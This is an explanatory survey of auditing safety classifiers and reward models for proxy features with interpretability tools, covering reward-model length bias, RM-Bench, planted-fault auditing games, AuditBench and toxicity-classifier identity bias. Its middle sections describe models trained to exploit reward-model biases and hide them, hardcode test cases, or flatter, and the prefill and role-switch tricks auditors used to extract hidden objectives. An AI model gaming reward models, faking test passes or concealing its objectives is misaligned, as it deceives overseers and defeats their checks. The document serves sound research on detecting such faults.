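# Using interpretability tools to audit safety classifiers and reward models for proxy features

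## What a proxy feature is and how an audit looks for one

Developers of large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, use further training and additional models to keep the generated text safe and useful. A safety classifier may label a request as harmful or harmless, and a reward model may score how good an answer is. Both learn their rules from examples, and a learned rule can differ from the one the developers intended even if the two agree on almost every example the developers checked.

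A proxy feature is a property that a model uses in place of the one its developers want it to judge, because the two were correlated in its training data. Researchers also call it a shortcut or a spurious feature. For example, a harm classifier may respond to a keyword that was common in the harmful examples, and a reward model meant to score quality may respond to length instead. Interpretability researchers study what trained models compute internally. They have built tools that can find proxy features, and some now use those tools to audit safety classifiers and reward models.

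### The audited systems and their training data

A guard model is a separate model that reads a prompt or a response and labels it harmful or harmless. Developers train it on texts already labeled by human annotators or another model, and toxicity classifiers for online comments are trained the same way. Training relies only on these labels, so using any feature that distinguishes the harmful texts from the harmless ones will lower the training error. For instance, if most of the harmless responses in the data are refusals, an apology becomes a good predictor of the harmless label.

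Developers teach a chat model to refuse by fine-tuning it on harmful requests paired with refusals and harmless requests paired with answers, often followed by training on preferences. Whatever rule the model learns is stored in its own weights rather than in a separate model. The most visible fault in refusal behaviour is over-refusal, where the model refuses a harmless request, for example because it contains an alarming word.

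A reward model scores responses. It learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied datasets in which these labels came from human annotators, upvotes on Stack Exchange, or whether a language model had been told to write a good or a bad answer. Developers use the scores to train another model, called the policy, or to pick the highest-scoring of N generated answers (best-of-N).

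The usual link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model. The probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal rewards each have a predicted probability of 0.5 of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 0.73, and a lead of two raises it to 0.88. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss has no term for quality, so any feature that helps to predict the recorded choices lowers it.

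### How a weak cue becomes a strong one

Reward models can rely on length more than their training data warrant. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer was preferred in 55.7%, 59.6% and 63.1% of the pairs in their datasets, where chance would give 50%. Yet when reward models trained on the same data scored several answers to one prompt, the scores correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67.

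Part of this amplification is arithmetic. Suppose a reward model has learned only that the longer answer wins 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, the best it can do is score the longer answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher, which corresponds to exactly that 60% probability. But anyone who uses the scores to choose between answers takes the higher-scoring one, so a cue that is right 60% of the time decides every choice. Real reward models know more than length, though perhaps less than one would hope. Singhal and colleagues found that the model's confidence on most training pairs stayed near zero throughout training, and that its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, tended to follow length.

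The learning process can add to the effect. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built artificial datasets with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a shortcut that predicted it less well. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time but its signal was 64 times as strong in the input, neural networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and deeper networks showed more. The experiments used synthetic vectors and images, so applying the results to text requires assuming that length and formatting are easy to extract and correctness is hard, which seems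 a safe assumption.

A model's reliance on a proxy feature is how much its output changes when that feature changes and everything relevant stays the same. Comparing the model with an optimal classifier helps determine whether that reliance is a fault. If length correlates with quality in the data, some reliance on length improves predictions on similar data. That reliance becomes harmful when the correlation no longer holds, for example when a policy learns to write longer answers that are no better.

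More data of the same kind doesn't help either. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a policy trained on preference pairs can come to rely on a spurious feature. The feature may differ on average between winners and losers, and so predict the winner directly. Or it may correlate with the features that do matter, and so gain some of their predictive power. Both depend on the distribution the pairs come from, so adding more pairs from that distribution doesn't remove the reliance. The analysis assumes a simple log-linear policy but uses the same logistic loss. The remedy studied in the paper is to add ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ only in the spurious feature.

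### The tools

The most direct tool is the counterfactual pair, two texts that differ, as far as possible, in only one attribute. The auditor compares the model's scores for the two, which requires no access to the model's internals. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes a pair in which a sentence on the benefits of exercise is turned into a numbered list with the same content. Across such pairs, preference models favoured the structured version 89.5% of the time. In the training data, when only one of two answers had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The gap between those figures overstates the fault somewhat, because people who judged the rewritten pairs also liked the lists, and the reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of these pairs. The fault is clearer for jargon. Annotators had chosen the answer with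 jargon 54.4% of the time, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the rewritten pairs.

Auditors usually have a language model write the counterfactuals, but language models also make changes nobody requested. GPT-4o, for example, tends to correct typos whatever it is asked to change. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by rewriting twice. It compares the first rewrite with a second one that restores the original attribute. Both texts have had their typos fixed, so the unwanted change cancels out. This works only if the rewriter makes the same stray changes in both directions.

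Other tools work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it reads a text. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads one property off these numbers. The version most common in audits takes a difference of means. The auditor collects activations h⁺ from texts that have the property and h⁻ from texts that lack it, and computes

p = (mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻), scaled to length 1

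The result is a direction, a line in activation space along which the property increases or decreases. For a new text, the product p · h of the direction p and the text's activations h measures how far the activations lie along that line. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) build such probes for reward models. They use the last layer's activations at the final word of the answer, which the model's next component turns into a score.

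Once auditors have a direction they can remove it by projection:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

The new activations have no component along p, and their components at right angles to p are unchanged. When p is a difference of means and the projection is done once, the method is called mean projection. Two related methods are also common. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a classifier for the property, projects out the direction it uses, and repeats until linear classifiers fail. LEACE computes the smallest change to the activations after which no linear classifier can recover the property. These guarantees cover only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one may still recover the property.

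A probe requires the auditor to name the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a network that rewrites activations as a few active entries from a large learned dictionary. An encoder computes how strongly each entry i is active, and a decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the entries' directions dᵢ:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · h + bᵢ)

ĥ = c + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the vectors eᵢ and dᵢ and the constants bᵢ and c to minimise the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² plus a penalty, λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖, on the total activity. The penalty makes the code sparse, because activating an entry lowers this sum only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million entries on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and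 on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word).

The entries, called SAE features, come without names, so researchers label each one by collecting the texts that activate it most strongly and looking for what those texts share. Templeton and colleagues also had a second model grade, on a scale from 0 to 3, how well a proposed label fitted the text on which the feature was active. These labels describe only when a feature is active, so they tested separately whether changing the feature altered the model's output. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, and an audit of the dictionary would miss a proxy in the remainder.

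Ablation means removing or zeroing a feature, a direction or a component to see what changes. For an SAE feature, it means subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activations and running the rest of the model on the result.

### Four questions

These tools yield different kinds of evidence, and audits go wrong when they take one kind for another. For any suspected proxy feature there are four things to find out:

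1. Is the feature readable inside the model?
2. Does it go with the output?
3. Does changing it alone change the output?
4. Does removing it improve behaviour on new data?

A yes to any of these leaves the next one open.

A probe can read a property from a network even when that property does not affect the network's answers. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still read the tense of new sentences from one such network with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% for the same network trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from ready-made word representations, and probe accuracy fell to around 60% when the networks learned their own from scratch. The review *Understanding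 AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a probe may itself rely on a correlate of the property it is supposed to read, in which case the probe has a proxy feature too.

A feature can correlate with a model's output without affecting it. Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The typos lowered the reward model's scores, so those reviews scored lower on average, and a naive comparison would show a penalty for vowels. When the researchers used the double rewrite, the measured effect of the vowel stayed close to zero however many typos they added. The same confusion arises in ordinary data, where comparing average scores from several leading reward models gave much larger effects for length than rewriting did.

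*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features that make a property readable from a model's activations also affect its answers. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements to mark as true or false, with an instruction to answer deceptively, and used an existing probe that reads truth from the model's activations. They ranked SAE features by alignment with the probe's direction and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Ablating features from this overlap flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on probe alignment and 1% for random features. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the overlap features flipped 12.2% and the probe-only features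 8.5%, so 27% is best treated as an upper figure. A direction that reads a property well may therefore consist largely of features that the model barely uses.

Removing a feature can change a model's output without improving its accuracy. In the same experiment, ablating 16 of the overlapping features over 800 statements turned 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true, but accuracy under the deceptive instruction did not rise from 40%. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) proves that, in linear regression with more parameters than data points, removing a spurious feature can lower accuracy, even when the feature is equally common with every label, and can make the model more susceptible to other spurious features. The paper reports the same pattern in nonlinear models, including one for detecting toxic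 comments.

The idea of removing a property and measuring the effect on the main task goes back to *Amnesic Probing* (2020), by Yanai Elazar and colleagues. Their method includes two controls that also apply here, which *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes. Removing the property must harm performance more than removing an equal amount of random information, and restoring the property must bring performance close to its original level. Without the comparison to random removal, an auditor can't tell whether the property matters or the model would perform worse after any interference.

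### A worked example

Suppose a reward model computes its score as 1.0 times correctness plus 0.5 times length. A short correct answer (correctness 1, length 1) scores 1.5, and a long wrong answer (correctness 0, length 4) scores 2.0. The model assigns the right preference a probability of σ(1.5 − 2.0), or 0.38. If an auditor finds the length direction and projects it out, the scores become 1.0 and 0, and the probability rises to σ(1.0), or 0.73.

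This repair works as intended only if the length direction carries nothing except length. Suppose the auditor built the probe from examples in which the long answers were one unit longer on average and were correct 75 percentage points more often (an extreme figure, chosen to give round numbers). The difference of means in correctness and length is then (0.75, 1), which scales to the direction (0.6, 0.8). Projecting that direction out changes the reward to 0.4 times correctness minus 0.3 times length. The model now responds less than half as strongly to correctness, and it penalises length.

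| Reward after the intervention | Short correct over long wrong | Long correct over short wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No change: 1.0 × correctness + 0.5 × length | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Pure length direction removed: 1.0 × correctness | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Mixed direction removed: 0.4 × correctness − 0.3 × length | 0.79 | 0.38 |

On the pair of answers that prompted the audit, the botched repair looks better than the clean one. The damage shows only on pairs where the longer answer is correct. On those, the probability of preferring the correct answer drops from 0.92 to 0.38, because the model's original bias toward long answers has become a bias against them.

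Better examples reduce the problem. Fein and colleagues build their length probe from a concise and a verbose version of the same correct answer, which holds correctness fixed. They still warn that spurious features correlate with quality and with one another, so removing a single direction may redirect a bias instead of eliminating it. A model's representation of length may also overlap with its representation of thoroughness, in which case no choice of examples will separate them. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes the same difficulty in fairness work, using the example of a classifier that screens CVs. Some professions are strongly associated with gender, so erasing gender from the activations also erases part of what identifies the profession. The paper's method, SPLICE, removes the unwanted property while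 preserving the activations' covariance with the label of interest. This requires labels for that quantity, which may be scarce for something like answer quality.

### RM-Bench

Several audits of reward models report their results on a test that builds in the comparison made in the table. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, collected prompts in chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong response. The safety prompts include harmless ones that sound alarming, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game, for which the wrong response is a refusal. Every response exists in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing each style of the right response with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. The score is the share of comparisons in which the right response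 gets the higher reward, and it comes in three splits:

- **Easy:** the right response is the longer or more richly formatted one.
- **Normal:** both responses have the same style.
- **Hard:** the wrong response is the longer or more richly formatted one.

One of their examples concerns Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment about quantum superposition. The model they tested gave a correct one-sentence answer a reward of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the answer wrong, lowered the reward to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised the reward to 4.66.

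*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) trained a reward model on a widely used preference dataset and found a typical pattern, with accuracy of 87.6% on Easy, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard. Random scores would achieve 50%, so style outweighed substance on most of the Hard pairs. People therefore focus mostly on the Hard split when someone proposes a repair. But an intervention that merely turned a preference for length into a penalty on it would also raise the Hard score, while lowering the Easy one, so Hard accuracy alone can't show that a repair is real.

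## Tests in which the proxy was planted and the answer known

Nobody has a complete list of the proxies that a real guard model or reward model uses, so nobody can say how many an audit missed. Some researchers therefore train a model to rely on a proxy they chose, confirm that it does, and then test whether an auditor can find the proxy.

These tests show how much an auditor has to know beforehand. An auditor who already suspects a particular feature, such as length, only has to check whether the model uses it. Otherwise, the auditor must also work out which feature to check. Counterfactual pairs and linear probes help only with the checking.

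### Explanations of image classifiers

An early, discouraging result came from image classifiers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted three signals in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In the training data, each signal appeared with a single class. To check whether a model relied on a signal, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They called the model spurious if more than 85% of those images switched to the signal's class, and normal if, for every signal, fewer than 10% did.

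The tests covered three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution shades each part of an image by its estimated influence on the output. Concept activation, in a version called TCAV, measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies. Training point ranking lists the training images that mattered most for one prediction.

When the researchers knew the signal, attribution maps marked the tag. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, maps from hand X-ray models that relied on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that marked only the tag. But maps from normal models scored 0.46 to 0.61 on the same images, so the methods highlighted the tag even when the model didn't use it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes without these false alarms, provided that someone specified them, but it missed the blur.

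To simulate an unknown signal, the researchers compared explanations from spurious and normal models on clean images, which are what an unsuspecting engineer would look at. They concluded that none of the methods gave a reliable warning, but the scores are less clear-cut. For the tag, three of the four attribution methods gave maps with a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42, roughly what the paper's rule of thumb calls weak, so the maps did differ between the models. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) offers a different way to score explanations for this setting and argues that some of them may detect unknown signals. However, an engineer with one model to audit has no normal model to compare it with.

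A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, supports the pessimistic reading. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. Those who saw only the predictions gave the model that relied on a spurious signal a median rating of 4. Those who also saw one of three kinds of explanation, without a warning about spurious signals, gave it a median of 3, which is short of a rejection. With a warning, the median fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two methods.

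These results are now of historical interest. TCAV requires the auditor to name the signal, but with a sparse autoencoder the auditor only has to recognise it in a list of features. Language models can also act as auditors, proposing possible proxies and testing them in conversation.

### Choosing features by hand

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether people can pick a proxy out of such a list. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using professional biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset. As a worst case, they included only male professors and female nurses in the training set, so gender predicted the label perfectly and the labels could not be used to distinguish a profession classifier from a gender classifier. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors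 and female nurses.

Their method, SHIFT, starts by estimating how much each SAE feature matters to the classifier. Zeroing every feature in turn would be slow, so they approximated the effect from gradients:

effect of zeroing feature i on the loss ≈ −fᵢ × (average slope of the loss with respect to fᵢ)

Here fᵢ is the feature's activation, and the average covers ten points between zero and that activation. This left 67 features with sizeable effects. For each one, the researchers read the texts that activated it most strongly, looked at which words became more or less likely when they ablated it, and decided whether it was related to profession. They judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same confounded data.

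The table gives accuracy on the balanced test set. Gender accuracy measures how well the classifier's output predicts gender, so 50% is ideal. The worst group is the one of the four combinations of gender and profession on which the classifier is least accurate.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
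| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 SAE features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier had mostly learned gender. SHIFT removed nearly all of its dependence on gender, and retraining on the confounded data did not bring it back. Concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by its similarity to a set of named concepts, left more of the dependence in place. In SHIFT, a person judges which features to remove, without needing balanced labels. This worked as well overall as using balanced labels to choose the features, and better for the worst group. The researchers tried to do the same with individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none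 of them.

SHIFT requires the auditor to know the task but not the proxy. The experiment doesn't fully test that advantage, because the people judging the features had built the dataset and knew gender was the confound. The judgement was also fairly easy, since a feature for female-associated language clearly doesn't belong in a profession classifier. Researchers have since tried similar edits on reward models, which pose harder cases. A feature that responds to step-by-step explanation, for example, might be a matter of style or a real part of quality.

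### The auditing game

Samuel Marks was also the first author of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), which reports a blind test on a much larger model. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then rewarded the model for acting on 47 of the biases. It also acted on the other five, and on new ones described in a prompt. It had therefore learned a general proxy for a good answer, namely whatever reward models supposedly score highly. Further training taught it not to reveal this.

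Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. To succeed, a team had to trace the odd behaviour to the supposed reward-model biases and identify more than 90% of them. Three teams received the model's weights and training data, which included a pretraining corpus of 4.5 million sequences. The invented documents made up 0.01% of that corpus.

| Team | Access | Outcome | Hours until discovery (total researcher-hours) |
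|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | Found the documents through an SAE feature | 1.5 (1.5) |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Found them through chat, then an SAE feature | 11 (31) |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Found them through chat and keyword search | 6 (10) |
| 4 | Chat access only | Failed, with under 15% of the behaviours identified | 14+ (70+) |

Team 1's only auditor gave the model a sentence describing the assistant as an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the SAE features that became active. One of them was most active on the invented documents. Team 3 started the model's replies with a fake private note about what it should remember not to mention. The model's continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team search terms, but a made-up name that recurred in the data led the team to the documents slightly sooner.

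Team 1's time overstates how much SAEs helped. The organisers had planned a single team with SAEs and split it only after one member had found the documents in 90 minutes, so that time is the fastest person's in a larger group. Marks and colleagues also found later that the SAE had been unnecessary. They used the same sentence as a query for semantic search, with a small off-the-shelf model that compares texts by meaning, and one of the invented documents was the 20th closest match. That search did not use the audited model, so the SAE feature may only have been matching text about AI behaviour with other text about AI behaviour.

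The training data mattered more than the weights. Team 3 had the weights but only chatted with the model and searched the data, and it succeeded where Team 4 failed. The comparison isn't clean, because Team 4's members came from outside Anthropic.

After the game, Marks and colleagues compared eight techniques, this time knowing the answer:

- **Keyword search** worked mainly for someone who already had a good idea of the right words.
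- **Semantic search** worked for descriptions of AI behaviour and for some descriptions of individual biases, such as recommending popular movies. It usually failed when the query was an example of the behaviour.
- **Starting the model's reply** produced mentions of reward models or of training from human feedback in 11% of replies to one such opening, even though the model had trained against this kind of attack.
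- **Stepping outside the assistant role** also worked. Plain text about the assistant, which the model had to continue, revealed the biases in 11.4% of attempts. Having the model write the user's side of a conversation did so in 1.2%.
- **Inspecting active SAE features** succeeded on some prompts where semantic search failed, including examples of the odd behaviour.
- **Ranking SAE features by causal effect** on a strange piece of output surfaced the right features too, but only with settings that an auditor might not think to choose.
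- **Looking at the marker that opens the assistant's turn** turned up 83 SAE features that were active more than 90% of the time. Two of them concerned reward-model biases.
- **Adding noise to the activations** revealed the secret in under 1% of attempts.

SAEs connected a strange recipe to documents that bore little resemblance to it, which text search couldn't do. It is unclear whether a blind auditor would have used them that way, and Marks and colleagues concluded that only further blind experiments could show how much interpretability helps in practice.

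### Automated auditors

Four teams are too few to rank tools. People can't play the game again once they know the answer, but language models can repeat it as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools that solved the same game in 13% of runs. The agent tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, and pooling findings from many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

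A single game may also favour one tool by accident. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. They planted each of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or deference to users who are wrong, in four ways. These combined two ways of teaching the behaviour, from example conversations or from documents describing it, with two ways of then training the model not to confess. The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and received one extra tool at a time. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any was right.

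| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success across all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper model that writes plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper model that prompts the target to write user messages | 53.2% |
| Helper model that writes openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

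The three best tools did not require access to the model's internals. Without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat, because the agent used them rarely and badly. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never tried it.

SAEs gave little benefit on any of the four types of model, though they helped with particular behaviours. One model expressed scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, and in 8 of 16 when SAE features about AI governance suggested the topic. With each of two helper-model tools, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16. Another model faked solutions to programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE showed features for the problems' input and output formats, which was a good clue, but the agent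 asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. An auditor can see the right evidence and still fail to form the right hypothesis, a difficulty Adebayo's participants also had with an unknown signal.

Anthropic's natural-language autoencoder (NLA) tries to make that step easier by describing activations in sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the audited model together. One copy, V, turns an activation h into a short text, and the other, R, tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training minimises the average of

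‖h − R(V(h))‖²

A description scores well only if it carries enough information to recover the activation. The NLAs in the paper account for 60% to 80% of the variance.

The researchers reran the auditing game with an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in one version they withheld the training data, which the human team that failed had also lacked. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and under 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, and found references to known reward-model biases. The NLA's training text contained none of the invented documents, although its starting weights came from the audited model and so carried some trace of them. SAEs trained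 on the same generic text did not reliably help. This fits earlier results, in which agents succeeded with an SAE whose training data included the invented documents and failed with one whose data did not.

The NLA no longer helped when the agent could search the pretraining corpus. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost at once. When it could also search the later training data, it did worse because it mostly searched there, and the NLA helped again.

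The descriptions also need checking. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, they were right about general topics around 64% of the time but about specific details only 24% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes in them and test the resulting hypotheses by other means. The descriptions also depend on the layer used. Those from NLAs trained on a later layer of the same model included references to individual biases but not to reward models.

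### From planted faults to natural ones

The AuditBench results are a reason for caution in applying any of these rates to real systems. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest type of model and 22.2% with the hardest. The model types had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in the training used to plant and conceal them. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Accidental faults come from yet another kind of training, and nobody knows where in this range the success rate for finding them would fall.

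Planting can make a fault too easy to find. The auditing game's training data explicitly stated the model's objective, whereas a real preference dataset contains no document stating that annotators favour long answers. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's activations, while natural faults may be more diffuse. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which proposes standards for models with planted faults, lists what earlier studies measured. For the auditing game, it lists the rate of the planted behaviour but no check of general chat ability or of whether the activations still looked natural. If planting disturbed the activations, a tool could succeed by detecting the disturbance rather than the fault.

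In one respect, these tests are harder than an audit of a classifier or reward model, because much of the difficulty in the auditing game and AuditBench comes from training the model not to reveal what was planted in it. A guard model that reacts to a keyword has had no such training, and it returns a label or score for any text the auditor submits. An auditor who suspects a particular keyword can test whether it matters with a few counterfactual pairs. Thinking of the keyword is harder, although researchers have begun to automate that as well for reward models.

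The success rates also don't account for false alarms. Every model in AuditBench and the one in the auditing game had a planted fault, and the agent was not penalized for getting nine guesses out of ten wrong. Adebayo and colleagues did include normal models, which let them discover that attribution maps marked a tag the model ignored. In a real audit, where there may be many suspected proxies and the answer is unknown, each one needs its own causal test.

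Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an audit of a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before that word. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". Across five such conversations, the descriptions named the eventual language well before the model wrote anything in it. The researchers suspected that some fine-tuning examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and then found examples that fit. In that data, hints about the user's first language predicted the response language better than the prompt language did, which would make those hints a proxy feature. Finding these examples supports the explanation,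 and retraining without them would test it directly.

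## Toxicity classifiers that react to the names of groups

The oldest well-documented case of an unintended proxy in a safety classifier comes from Jigsaw, a technology incubator owned by Google's parent company. Its early toxicity classifiers gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the fault to the training data, measured it and partly fixed it.

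They had trained a neural network on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labeled as toxic or not. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test set, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had a similar rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(toxic, given "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

A comment containing "gay" was about six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment. By the same calculation, only 11% of comments containing "black" were toxic. Treating "gay" as a sign of toxicity lowered the training error, and the data contained too few harmless uses of the word for the network to learn the exceptions.

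### The template test

Ordinary comments are a poor test of this fault because people use different group names in different contexts. Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and filled each one with about 50 identity terms in turn. Some templates, such as "I am a X person, ask me anything", are harmless whatever X is, while others, such as "I hate all X", are toxic. This gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so any difference in scores between terms must come from the terms themselves.

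To summarise the differences, they computed the false positive rate (the share of harmless sentences that the classifier calls toxic) for all the sentences together and for each term t, and added up the gaps:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

They did the same for false negatives, the toxic sentences that the classifier misses. Both sums depend on the threshold, the score above which a sentence counts as toxic, but some moderators use the scores only to sort comments. The AUC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random toxic text scores higher than a random harmless one.

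But computing the AUC separately for each group can hide the fault. In an invented example, every comment containing "short" scores too high, but the toxic ones still score above the harmless ones. The AUC within that group is 0.93, the same as for "tall". Dixon and colleagues therefore computed a "pinned" AUC, for which they mixed each group's comments with an equal number drawn from the whole set. The pinned AUC was 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for "tall". *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) later introduced more threshold-free measures and a large test set of real comments labeled for the groups they mention.

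### Adding harmless examples

To fix the problem, the researchers added 4,620 texts from Wikipedia articles that used the over-represented terms harmlessly. Raters checked 1,000 of these texts and confirmed that 99.5% were not toxic. Toxic comments tend to be short, so the researchers balanced the data separately at each length. Otherwise the network might have learned that the terms are harmless only in long texts. As a control, they added the same number of random article texts to another copy of the training data. They trained the network ten times on each version of the data.

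| Measure | Original | Random texts added | Harmless uses added |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive difference | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| False negative difference | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Pinned AUC difference | 6.37 | 6.84 | 4.07 |
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on the templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

The random texts did not help, so the improvement came from the harmless uses of the terms. But over two thirds of the false positive difference remained. A single classifier could not reach a sum of 74 with about 50 terms, so the figures presumably pool the ten training runs. If so, a typical term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and by 10 or 11 points after it.

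The repair barely reduced the classifier's performance on ordinary comments, but someone had to list the terms first. Dixon and colleagues also expected trouble with words such as "white" and "black", which have many uses unrelated to people.

### Dialect

A classifier can penalise a group even when the text doesn't name it. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not unique to them. In two widely used collections of tweets, use of the dialect correlated with the label "offensive" in the first (0.42) and "abusive" in the second (0.35). A classifier trained on the first collection labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in the dialect offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For a classifier trained on the second, the false positive rate for "abusive"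 was 26.0% for tweets in the dialect and 4.5% for those in white-aligned English.

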